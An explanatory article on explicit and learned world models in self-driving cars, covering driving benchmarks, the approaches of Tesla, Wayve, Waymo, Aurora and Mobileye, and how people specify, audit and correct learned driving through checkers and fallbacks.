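# Explicit and implicit world models in self-driving cars, and human oversight of learned driving

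## What a driving system has to know about the road

A self-driving car turns measurements from cameras, and in many designs from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), into steering, acceleration and braking. To do this well, it needs a world model, which is some representation of the road and how it will change over the next few seconds. Its driving policy is the function that takes in sensor data and a route and outputs a planned path or control commands. The policy is now usually a neural network, a very large calculation whose settings, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Engineers disagree about the form the world model should take. It can be a list of objects and lanes that a person could read, or it can exist only in numbers inside the policy that nobody wrote. The choice affects how the car drives and how much control people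 have over the driving.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, issued when it opened the case. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the system detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. NHTSA is investigating whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time. A system that can detect children can brake for one it sees, but to slow down beforehand it needs some representation of the fact that a parked vehicle can hide a child.

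### Two descriptions of one street

One way to hold the scene with the van is a list that the system refreshes several times a second. It might look like this:

| Object | Distance ahead | To the side | Speed | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 24 m | 2 m right | 0 m/s | kerb, partly in the car's lane |
| Oncoming car | 70 m | 3 m left | 8 m/s | opposite lane |
| Adult on foot | 31 m | 6 m left | 1 m/s | pavement |

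Anyone can check such a list against a video of the street. But the list holds only the kinds of entry its designers provided for, and the child is not on it because no sensor has detected the child. If the car is to slow down for the van, somebody has to add another kind of entry, such as an area the sensors cannot see, and the planner has to use it.

A neural network can represent the same scene as a latent state, a few hundred numbers (0.83, −1.42, 0.07 and so on) that summarise the sensor data. None of them has an assigned meaning. The van may affect eighty of them at once, and a single number may respond to vans, wet asphalt and evening light together. The latent state might also represent the possible child. If the human drivers in the training data slowed down beside parked vans, a network that copies them will tend to slow down too, and its latent state must then differ between a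 street with a van and a street without one. Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether that difference represents a person who may be hidden or just a link between large white shapes and lower speeds.

People use the word "explicit" in two senses. They may mean that the world model is a separate part of the system, with its own inputs and outputs, or that a person can read its contents. The object list is explicit in both senses. A learned predictor can be separate and still unreadable. It takes the current latent state and a trajectory (the planned positions of the car over the next few seconds) and computes the latent state that would follow. Engineers can identify, test and replace this part, but its output is another few hundred unnamed numbers. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, that the errors of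 one such predictor, LAW, can be hard to diagnose. A world model is implicit when it is not a separate part of the system and the knowledge of the road exists only in the policy's weights and intermediate calculations.

The reverse case is also common. Many networks produce labelled boxes or a road map that people can read, alongside a planned path that need not depend on them. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary supervision, where such tasks are used in training and dropped from the finished car, from auxiliary interfaces, which stay visible while the car drives. Training on these tasks can improve the driving even if nobody looks at the outputs. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind a widely used driving benchmark, tested this on a planner called TransFuser. Removing the task of drawing a road map from above lowered its score from 84.0 to 81.6, whereas removing object detection left it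 at 84.0. (Retraining the same network from different random starts moved the score by about half a point.) For oversight, a box on the screen is less useful if the plan does not depend on it. A network that computes boxes and plan in parallel from the same latent features can show a correct box around a pedestrian and still plan a path through it.

### From sensor data to steering, and how the parts learn

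*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of stages. Perception identifies objects and drivable areas from sensor data, while localisation finds the car's position on a map. Prediction estimates how each object will move over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the street with the van, perception supplies the three rows of the table, prediction projects the oncoming car forward at 8 m/s, planning shifts the path half a metre to the left, and control turns the wheel.

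Each stage that learns has its own training signal. A detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes, and a predictor learns from recordings of how traffic moved. The planner is often a set of hand-written rules. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) identify this division as the chain's weakness. The detector is trained for average precision over objects, while the planner is designed for safety and comfort, so no stage is optimised directly for good driving, and errors accumulate from one stage to the next. Information is also lost between stages. If a shoe is visible beside the van's bumper but falls below the detector's threshold, the planner receives no information about it.

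End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a driving system together, using errors in the final driving output. When the planned path is wrong, an algorithm works backwards through the calculation and slightly changes every weight, including those that process the camera images, in the direction that would have reduced the error. The term refers only to how a system learns. Chen and colleagues point out that such a system need not be one black box, and several that they and Guan and colleagues discuss keep recognisable parts for objects, maps and predicted movement.

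In imitation learning, the error signal comes from recorded human driving. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over the recordings, where s is the situation, a is what the human driver did, π(s) is what the policy would do, and ℓ measures the distance between the two actions. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to define good driving. Chen and colleagues describe two standing problems. First, the policy trains only on situations that human drivers got into, so a small drift can take it into situations the recordings do not cover, where its next error is likely to be larger. Second, it can learn to rely on a false cue. A policy that receives its own speed as an input may learn that a car already slowing should keep slowing, and never learn to brake for a child.

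Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a reward instead of recorded driving. The policy tries actions, usually in simulation because some will be dangerous, and training makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. Unlike imitation, this method requires someone to define good driving. Typical rewards are for making progress and avoiding collisions, but Chen and colleagues warn that rewards this simple may encourage risky driving. Developers often combine imitation and reinforcement learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a sequence in which imitation first teaches the policy ordinary human driving habits. Reinforcement learning then trains it on rare and dangerous cases, with rewards for wider safety margins, smoother motion and fewer human interventions.

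### How researchers score driving

The simplest measure is average displacement error, the distance between the planned position and the human driver's actual position, averaged over all time steps. It is easy to compute, but it can rank plans in the wrong order. Suppose the human driver passed the van at 30 km/h. A plan that slows to 20 km/h falls further behind the recording every second, and its average error over four seconds, measured in half-second steps, is about 6 metres. A plan that keeps the speed but drifts half a metre to the right, into the corner of the van, has an error of at most half a metre. *NAVSIM* describes a second problem in an older dataset, nuScenes, where about three quarters of the scenes are plain straight driving and a network that ignored the cameras and used only the car's own motion reached record-low displacement errors.

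Displacement error is used in open-loop testing, which compares a plan with a recording without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the系统 policy drives on a road or in a simulator, so other cars brake in response, the view changes, and the policy has to recover from its own mistakes. Closed-loop tests reveal more, but they take far more computation, and simulated images still differ from real ones.

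The NAVSIM benchmark sits between the two. The policy receives real sensor data from one moment and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simple simulation then drives the car along it while everyone else moves as in the recording, whatever the car does. The result is the PDM score, which takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same formula to choose among its own candidate paths:

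PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise; being struck from behind does not count. DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road surface. If either NC or DAC is 0, the whole score is 0. EP is progress along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC, time to collision, drops to 0 if at any point the car would hit something within a set time by continuing at its current speed and heading. C, comfort, depends on limits for acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

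The human drivers' results in *NAVSIM* confirm the weights. They scored 100 on both multipliers and on time to collision, 99.9 on comfort and 87.5 on progress, and (5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 gives 94.8, the published total. Calculating the total from average scores doesn't work for most systems, and *S2Planner* (2026), which presents a newer planner, warns against it. TransFuser's averages give about 80, but its actual score is 84.0, because the benchmark multiplies scene by scene and failures tend to occur in the same scenes.

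The score handles the parked van rather badly. If nobody steps out during the recorded four seconds, a plan that makes full progress scores 1, and a cautious plan that covers 60 per cent of the distance scores 0.83. Caution raises a plan's score only in recordings where somebody steps out, and the underlying dataset, with 120 hours of driving, cannot contain many of those. The selection of scenes also works against caution. *NAVSIM* removes any scene in which the human driver's own path scores below 0.8, partly to get rid of faulty labels. By the formula, a human driver who slowed down and made less than about half of the available progress would usually score below 0.8.

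A policy that holds its speed and heading scores 20.6, and one given only its own motion and the navigation goal scores 65.6. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for DrivoR, a camera-only system, practically level with the human score of 94.8. DrivoR scores higher than the human drivers on progress (91.6 against 87.5), but it leaves the drivable area in 0.8 per cent of scenes, which they never do. The human drivers' perfect record is partly a result of how the scenes were selected, since any scene in which the human left the road would have scored 0 and been dropped.

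*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 83 planners with their results in closed-loop simulation. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results, while a one-stage PDM-type score had a correlation of 0.83 and a new two-stage version had 0.89. The planners received the true positions of objects and lanes instead of camera images, and the closed-loop runs lasted eight seconds. The figures therefore show that a PDM-type score can stand in for a short simulation, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a planner would drive on a real road.

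The two-stage test uses an extended score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new multipliers cover driving direction and traffic lights. The average now includes lane keeping and splits comfort into two measures. HC covers the motion just before and during the plan, and EC measures whether consecutive plans agree. A filter cancels most penalties that the human driver also incurs in the same scene, so a car can cross the centre line to get round a double-parked van without penalty if the human did. In the second stage, the policy plans again from artificial views, rendered from positions near where the human driver ended up. The views closest to the end of the policy's first plan count most, and the benchmark multiplies the results of the two stages. Other vehicles now react to the car, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. Comparing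 published EPDMS figures takes some care, because *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after a correction to the filter, and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) notes that one common set of test scenes uses only the first stage.

Both scores depend on a readable description of the scene, even when the policy being tested has none. *EPDMS Metrics*, from the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, defines a red-light violation as the car's outline overlapping a stop line whose signal requires a stop. To check time to collision, the software projects the outline forward by 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds and tests whether it overlaps the outlines of other objects. These checks require the positions of objects, lanes and lines, which the benchmark takes from labels and maps. A car on the road can run the same checks on its own plans only if some part of it supplies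 that description.

### Supervised cars, driverless cars and the tasks of oversight

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises and remains responsible. The label covers a wide range. Nebot and Berrio Perez use "L2++" for systems that can complete a whole city trip while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. At Level 4 the car drives itself within a defined area and set conditions, and nobody on board has to watch. The car in Santa Monica was of this kind and had no safety operator inside. (Level 3 lies between them: the system drives, and a person must take over when it asks. Level 5 would have no limits of area or conditions.)

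At every level, people who want to keep control of a car's behaviour have three tasks. The first is specifying, which means stating what the car should do in a form that changes what it does, for instance how slowly to pass double-parked cars outside a school. NHTSA investigators plan to examine the system's intended behaviour in school zones, which they can clearly establish only if somebody specified it. The second task is auditing, which means finding out what the car did and why. A speed log shows when the car braked, but it is harder to tell whether the system had taken the school into account before then. Finding that out depends on what the system represented at the time and whether anyone can read that representation.

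Correcting means changing the car's behaviour, during the drive or after it. An attentive supervisor in a Level 2 car can press the brake. A driverless car has no such supervisor, and a remote assistance employee, who answers the car's questions from a distance, cannot help when a child appears a second before impact. The correction then has to be a change to the driving system itself, which in the Santa Monica case was running on an estimated 3,067 cars.

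## The case for learning to drive without a written model

A fault in a driving system is fairly simple to fix when it lies in a rule that somebody wrote. Tesla, the London company Wayve, and comma.ai, which makes the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, have replaced most of the rules in their planners with neural networks. Their engineers know that this makes faults harder to fix. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says that Tesla used to build its system from explicit parts because they were much easier to debug (Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*). But he argues that there is a limit to how well such a system can drive.

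### From a steering network to a choice of paths

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski and colleagues, 2016) describes a small network that a team at the chip maker Nvidia trained to steer. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 weights. It took in an image from a camera behind the windscreen and put out one number, the curvature of the turn. The team trained it on about 72 hours of human driving, without labelling lanes or road edges. To teach it to recover from drifting, they added images from cameras mounted further left and right, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back. On ordinary roads in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The team counted each human intervention as six seconds, so this figure equals about one intervention every five minutes.

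In direct regression, the policy outputs a single action, and training penalises the squared distance between that action and what the human driver did. This works when there is one sensible action. Suppose water covers the car's lane, and half the drivers in the recordings swing 1.5 metres to the left while the other half slow down and go straight through. The mean of these actions, 0.75 metres to the left at an intermediate speed, gives the smallest average squared error. No driver chose that path, and it may put the car over the centre line with two wheels still in the water.

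Many newer planners avoid the problem by producing several paths and picking one. DrivoR, the camera-only planner that scores level with human drivers on NAVSIM, works roughly like this:

1. An image encoder cuts each camera image into patches, turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers), and compresses them into a much shorter set of vectors that summarises the scene.
2. The network holds a set of queries, which are vectors with starting values learned in training, and adds the car's own motion to them. For each query q it gives scene vector i the weight exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ), where kᵢ is a learned transformation of that vector, and then updates the query with the weighted sum. A query can in this way draw mostly on the part of the scene that matters for one kind of path.
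3. Each updated query becomes a candidate trajectory, a row of positions over the next four seconds.
4. A second part of the network scores every candidate, with separate estimates for things like collisions, road edges, progress and comfort. During training the right values come from a simulation that has labels for objects and lanes. On the road there are no labels, and the scorer has to estimate the values from the images.
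5. The car follows the candidate with the best combined score.

At the flooded lane, one candidate can go round the water and another through it, and the car commits to one of them.

It isn't clear how close this is to the commercial systems. Elluswamy's talks cover the inputs to Tesla's network (video from seven or eight cameras, speed, navigation instructions, sound) and its outputs (the next steering and acceleration), but include little about the steps between. The policy in comma.ai's *openpilot 0.11* (2026) is a small network that predicts actions from two seconds of context, and the published description includes no scoring stage.

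### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Elluswamy's standard example is a two-way road with a large puddle in the car's lane. The car can drive through the puddle or swing out into the oncoming lane. In the fullest version, from *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* in February 2026, Elluswamy (2026) points out that two reasonable rules, to stay out of the oncoming lane and to avoid puddles, conflict here.

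To handle the puddle in code, a conventional planner would add up penalties for each path and take the path with the lowest total. If driving through the puddle adds 10 points and crossing the centre line adds 30, the car always drives through the water. If crossing adds only 5, the car always swings out, even just below the crest of a hill. So the penalty for crossing should depend on whether another car is coming. But Elluswamy notes that seeing an empty lane is not enough, because the car may not be able to see far along it. If the manoeuvre takes four seconds and both cars travel at 50 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by about 110 metres, so the planner needs a clear view of at least that distance. It must also account for the depth of the water, and perhaps for a cyclist whom the car would soak. Each of these terms is easy to write down, but their relative weights are hard to set because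 they change from one street to the next.

Braking raises the same difficulty. A car can brake early and gently or late and hard, and whether passengers find it too timid or too rough depends on the speed and the situation. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network learns human values by training on human driving.

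The argument is convincing for comfort and manners, but less so for safety. In the puddle example, ignoring the need for a clear view can kill somebody, but an engineer can write that requirement in one line. Misjudging how much it matters to avoid the puddle mostly means a wet car. The example therefore supports learned preferences within written limits about as well as it supports having no written limits.

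Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, rejects that compromise. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that attempts to combine a rule-based system with a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, told Reuters that safety logic written in advance becomes brittle in situations that nobody predicted, while human drivers stay safe by growing more cautious when they don't know what comes next (Shirouzu, 2026). This objection is stronger against a long list of special cases than against a general limit on speed or sight distance, which still applies in a strange situation as long as the car can measure the distance.

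Learning from people doesn't remove the need to choose values. In the June 2026 version of his talk, Elluswamy says that some human drivers are dangerous and do horrible things for no good reason. Somebody at Tesla therefore has to decide whose driving the network should copy. Kendall says that Wayve can cleanly separate helpfully assertive driving from unhelpfully aggressive driving in its data. That distinction is a specification, though very different from a rule in code. Some ordinary rules also remain. When a listener in February asked how Tesla penalises collisions in simulated training, Elluswamy said that a model can supply the penalty or Tesla can use explicit collision checks.

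The benchmark scores have the same problem. The PDM score has no term for water, so a scorer trained to reproduce it is not trained to favor driving around a puddle. The extended score does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane where the human driver did it too. Its designers could not list the good reasons for crossing the line, so they relied on what the human had done, which is roughly Elluswamy's solution.

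### What the planner never receives

Elluswamy also criticizes the boundary between perception and planning. He calls it ill-defined and lossy, because perception has to pass on its uncertainty as well as its best guess, which is very hard in practice. In one Tesla video, a car waits for some chickens to cross a road, including a straggler. In another, a car meets geese that are standing still, so it backs up and drives round them. The movement of the birds' legs distinguishes the two cases, and Elluswamy doubts that anyone would want to build a chicken-leg detector and a predictor to go with it.

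In a more serious clip, from a highway, a car ahead starts to spin towards the barrier. It is at first moving away from the Tesla's path, so a simple check for crossing paths would find no danger. The Tesla is already braking at roughly 4 m/s² (about 14 km/h per second) before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back.

End-to-end training also adjusts the image processing. If braking late for spinning cars leads to errors, the early layers can become more sensitive to the signs of a spin without anyone having to add "spinning" to a list.

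Tesla picked these clips, and the talks don't include a count of how often the network missed such a cue or braked for nothing. In February, Elluswamy attributed the early braking in the highway clip to the other car's yaw rate (how fast it was turning), which was higher than a lane change requires. Yaw rate is a single number, so an object list could easily have a column for it. That makes the clip weaker evidence for learning without a written model. The birds are the better example because it is much harder to say in advance which columns would be needed to describe them.

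Elluswamy adds that conventional code can take longer in a busy scene because it branches, whereas a single network does about the same amount of calculation on every frame. Tesla's network sends a command to the car 36 times a second.

### Betting on data

In AI research, simple methods that can use more computation and data have tended to overtake methods built on human expertise, a pattern the computer scientist Rich Sutton called "the bitter lesson". Elluswamy counts Tesla's approach among the methods that benefit from more computation and data. *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, a 2025 comma.ai paper by Goff, Hogan, Hotz and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that a fully autonomous policy built from hard-coded rules and engineered features is "doomed to fail".

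Learning to drive takes a lot of data because the network must reduce a very large input to a very small output. By Elluswamy's rough count, thirty seconds of video and other inputs come to about two billion tokens (small chunks of data), from which the network has to produce two, one for steering and one for acceleration. Many false patterns will fit any modest set of recordings. For example, the network might learn to brake when tree branches shake. Varied data can rule out such patterns because it includes windy days on which nobody braked. Tesla's cars could record about 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is routine, so software on the cars picks out unusual moments for Tesla to collect, such as a passing fire engine or a case where the network's prediction differed from what happened.

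The best evidence for this approach is how well these systems cope with new places. Kendall says that Wayve first drove in Tokyo four months before journalists rode there in a Nissan with its software. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10 per cent of its best performance, and it then needed less for Germany. Elluswamy says that Tesla's first release in China used no Chinese training data. These are the companies' own accounts, and Kendall's is more informative because it also covers what transferred badly. Safety and smoothness carried over almost unchanged, but the handling of road signs, languages and local driving customs did not. A network that has learned to turn right at a red light in America has to learn not to do it in Germany, whereas a written rule would cover the difference in one line.

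None of these developers treats more recordings as sufficient. Kendall says that Wayve can't rely on more data alone to eliminate hallucinations, and that the architecture has to support a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Goff and colleagues say that comma.ai trains its policy in generated worlds, where it has to recover from its own mistakes, because pure imitation leads to drift.

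### What the developers can still look at

An end-to-end driving network can produce outputs other than steering. Elluswamy says that Tesla's network can predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, along with objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, and that it can answer questions in plain language about why it made a decision. It can build a three-dimensional picture by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that engineers can view from any angle. If a car parks too close to another, they can check whether the network misjudged the other car's shape.

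The steering may not depend on any of these outputs. In October 2025 Elluswamy said that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary, though it can help the network learn the right actions. In February Elluswamy compared such outputs to "reasoning traces", which engineers can check against the action the car took, and added that Tesla can attach them in training and detach them when the car drives. In June Elluswamy said that checking these traces is how Tesla can make guarantees about rare situations, which is a lot to expect from outputs the car can drive without. Elluswamy also describes a closer link between reasoning and action, in which the network takes extra time to write out its reasoning and then produces an action consistent with it. This is too slow for every decision, so the car would do it only where needed.

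One of openpilot's networks predicts lane lines, road edges and the car in front. In the release notes, comma.ai states that these outputs are only for display and play no part in the end-to-end policy, apart from a fallback that uses the car in front. Well-placed lane lines on the screen therefore show a driver only that this network can find lanes, because a different network does the steering.

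Wayve emphasizes language more. Its LINGO model can comment on a drive and answer questions about risks, and Kendall imagines engineers and regulators questioning a car this way. As of November 2025 the demonstrations ran on computers outside the car, but Kendall expected the next generation of onboard chips to be large enough to run the model. A fluent explanation can still be wrong about why the car acted as it did. Kendall doesn't promise that the explanations will be right, and he calls it naive to expect an intelligent machine to be strictly interpretable, meaning that someone could point to the one line of code that caused an outcome. Wayve's customers may want more. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, told Shirouzu that the system is the most advanced but that it is difficult to see how it makes decisions.

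### Parts behind the label

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that these systems are as undivided as their makers suggest. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Lee compares them with Waymo's system, which has three main parts but is also trained end-to-end. Waymo's network now learns what to include in its object descriptions, which used to be a fixed list of attributes. This weakens the complaint that boundaries between parts lose information, since a system can keep the boundaries and still learn what information to pass across them.

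Lee also noticed that Wayve's diagram of its network includes a "safety expert sub-system". He found no account of how it works, and the closest he found was a 2024 Wayve post about an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which the company trains with simulated data and can supply with extra sensors. Lee suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down such parts because investors prefer a story without them, and he expects Wayve to need more components that it can test separately. Shirouzu later reported that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths, which fits Lee's view. None of this contradicts Kendall's position, because he objected to adding rules, and a safety component can be learned. Wayve's post mentions the subsystem's latent representations, which suggests that engineers can identify the subsystem but can't necessarily interpret what it has learned.

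Each Tesla carries two chips with separate power supplies, which run copies of the same network and cross-check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but both copies are likely to make the same mistakes. The safety checks in comma.ai's openpilot are hand-written rules that compare values with fixed thresholds. comma.ai tests them by trying values on either side of each threshold, which nobody can do for a rule like "drive sensibly past a puddle".

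The disagreement is narrower than the companies' slogans suggest. Nearly all of them now train large networks on driving data. They differ over how many separate parts to keep, whether people can read what passes between those parts, and, most of all, whether anything outside the learned policy can overrule it.

### On the road in late 2026

Of the three companies, only Tesla carries passengers with nobody on board to take over. By June, its driverless taxis were running in Austin, Dallas and Houston, while 1.3 million customers' cars had the supervised version, including some in European countries that had recently approved it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that Tesla now aims to offer customers the driverless version in the second quarter of 2027, and only in cars that join its taxi fleet.

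The distances have grown fast. In July, Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles (about 610,000 km) with what it called "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The figure had passed one million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On 2 December the company announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that includes supervised driving or testing. Driving nine million miles in 90 days would take about 77 miles a day from each of the about 1,300 cars that a crowd-sourced tracker now counts. That is feasible for a taxi, but the fleet was probably smaller in September, so the two totals may not measure the same thing.

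There is less data on crashes. Liu (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, cites NHTSA data showing 17 known crashes of Tesla's Austin taxis between July 2025 and April 2026, two of them with minor injuries. All 17 cars had a safety monitor inside, so the count covers a supervised service, which also used older software.

Wayve began carrying Uber passengers on 3 September 2026, anywhere in London except the airports. Wayve (2026) describes the rides as supervised, and *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis, 2026) confirms that drivers remain on board. Cars with Wayve's software should go on sale to the public from 2027, starting with hands-off driving under the driver's supervision, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor. The openpilot system also relies on an attentive driver, and the version in which the network controls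 speed as well as steering is still labelled "Experimental". Evidence about this kind of design with no human in the car therefore comes only from Tesla, which has not published the breakdown of miles that outsiders would need to judge that evidence.

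## The case for readable parts and an independent check

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles (about 320 million km) with nobody at the wheel, and the company will not rely on a single network to turn sensor data into steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. The interview includes no test results, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would suit a company with its long head start. But the case for an independent check doesn't depend on Waymo's claim. Even very large networks sometimes produce nonsense, and a car in traffic can't go back and try again, so something other than the network should check each plan before the car carries it out. General Motors, the driverless-truck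 company Aurora, and Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers, have all built this idea into their designs.

### Readable parts in a system that learns end to end

None of these companies defends the classical chain of hand-built stages. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the older arrangement, with one network for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo now trains a few large networks end to end, so it disagrees with Tesla and Wayve about which parts of the system should stay readable and what should check its output.

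Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, lays out the design:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects and their attributes, which people can read, and also embeddings, which are lists of unnamed numbers like the latent state of the parked-van street.
2. A driving VLM (a vision-language model, which handles both images and text) works from the camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, and its job is rare scenes where the meaning matters more than the geometry. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane past it is clear, the geometry alone would let the car drive by. The VLM can signal that it should turn round or take another route.
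3. A world decoder receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, generates trajectories for the car, and also supplies "signals for trajectory validation".
4. A separate validation layer on board checks the trajectories.

These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones with the same structure to reproduce their behaviour. The VLM is also too slow for direct control, so the encoder handles immediate reactions and the VLM adds hints.

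The embeddings can carry details that the object list leaves out, such as a shoe too faint to count as an object. The validation layer can test a path against the readable objects and map. Waymo also uses them to run its simulator and score driving during training.

Keeping the parts separate does not by itself make them readable. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that people need some way to "wiretap" the middle of a learned system. Yoshida also describes a talk by Mathias Pillin, technology chief of Bosch Mobility, about a system with blocks for perception, fusion and planning. The interfaces between these blocks adapt as the blocks train together. When an audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces were, Pillin had no clear answer.

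GM's design also addresses the risk that a car may drive without using its readable outputs. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, explains that GM's trajectory generator receives the decoded object tracks and map as well as the embeddings. This links the readable outputs to the driving more closely than openpilot links its displayed lane lines to its steering. The generator can still learn to rely almost entirely on the embeddings, though. Engineers could test for this by deleting a pedestrian from the tracks and seeing whether the path changes. Agarwal also argues that guardrails around an otherwise opaque network are not enough, because they make the car safer but engineers still can't easily tell why the network proposed a bad path. The post contains no measurements, so it supports the logic of the design more than its performance.

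In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024), Aurora's chief executive, says that the company encodes the hard rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout the drive. The system learns the rest of its driving from expert drivers. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, and a network that copies them will do the same unless somebody intervenes. Urmson expects developers of pure end-to-end systems to patch one such habit after another until nobody can maintain the code. Kendall predicts a similar problem for anyone who adds rules to a learned system. Neither has published a comparison that would settle the disagreement.

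Many times a second, the truck's software proposes many possible behaviours, discards those a truck could not physically carry out, ranks the rest, and follows the best. DrivoR, the benchmark planner, works similarly, but its scores are all learned estimates. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that Aurora's ranking combines written invariants with a learned reward. The reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses recordings of expert drivers to find a scoring function that makes their choices the most probable. The written part matters most where recordings are scarce or unreliable. For example, few experts have met a car coming the wrong way down an interstate, and those who have may not have handled it well. Bagnell adds that all such rules depend on the system having the relevant concepts. Engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a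 meaningful notion of a roadway.

### A proposer, a checker and a fallback

A ranker always picks a plan, even if every candidate is bad, whereas a checker can reject a plan. The car then needs another one, so many designs have three parts: a proposer that plans the drive, a checker that tests each plan, and a fallback that takes over when a plan fails the check. The fallback often aims for a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

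Mobileye calls its version Primary-Guardian-Fallback and presents it as a generalised majority vote. Three systems can vote on whether to brake, but not on where the lane runs, because they may give three different answers. So the Primary proposes a lane, the Guardian checks whether it is valid, and the car uses the Fallback's answer if it isn't.

Suppose that each of the three is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The car gets a wrong answer in these cases:

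- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it: ε².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong too: ε²(1 − ε).
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it anyway, and the Fallback is wrong: ε²(1 − ε).

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, exactly the error rate of a two-out-of-three vote. If each system fails once in 10,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in 100 million. Mobileye's slides give the result as "order ε²", provided the failures are independent. That condition matters because a single shared cause can outweigh the failures the formula counts. If low sun makes all three systems fail together once in 100,000 cases, the combination fails more than 300 times as often as the formula predicts.

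BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, has one channel that combines data from all the sensors and aims for a comfortable drive, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). The system also computes safety constraints separately from each type of sensor, and it switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more of them. Requiring two violations prevents a single faulty sensor from triggering an emergency stop for an object that isn't there.

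Tests in simulation suggest that a checker can prevent many crashes. When *SafetyNet* (2021) added a fallback layer to a learned planner, collisions fell by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5 per cent. Planners have improved since then, and a better planner makes fewer mistakes for the checker to catch.

In a newer test, *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) left TransFuser v6, a strong recent network, unchanged and put a guard between it and the car's controls. The guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. Each rule uses the scene to set a limit on the throttle and brake or on the steering. If the network's command x₀ breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest command that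 satisfies all the rules, which is the permitted x that minimises ½‖x − x₀‖². Success on the test routes rose by 15 per cent and safety-critical collisions fell by up to 53 per cent, with no loss in the overall driving score.

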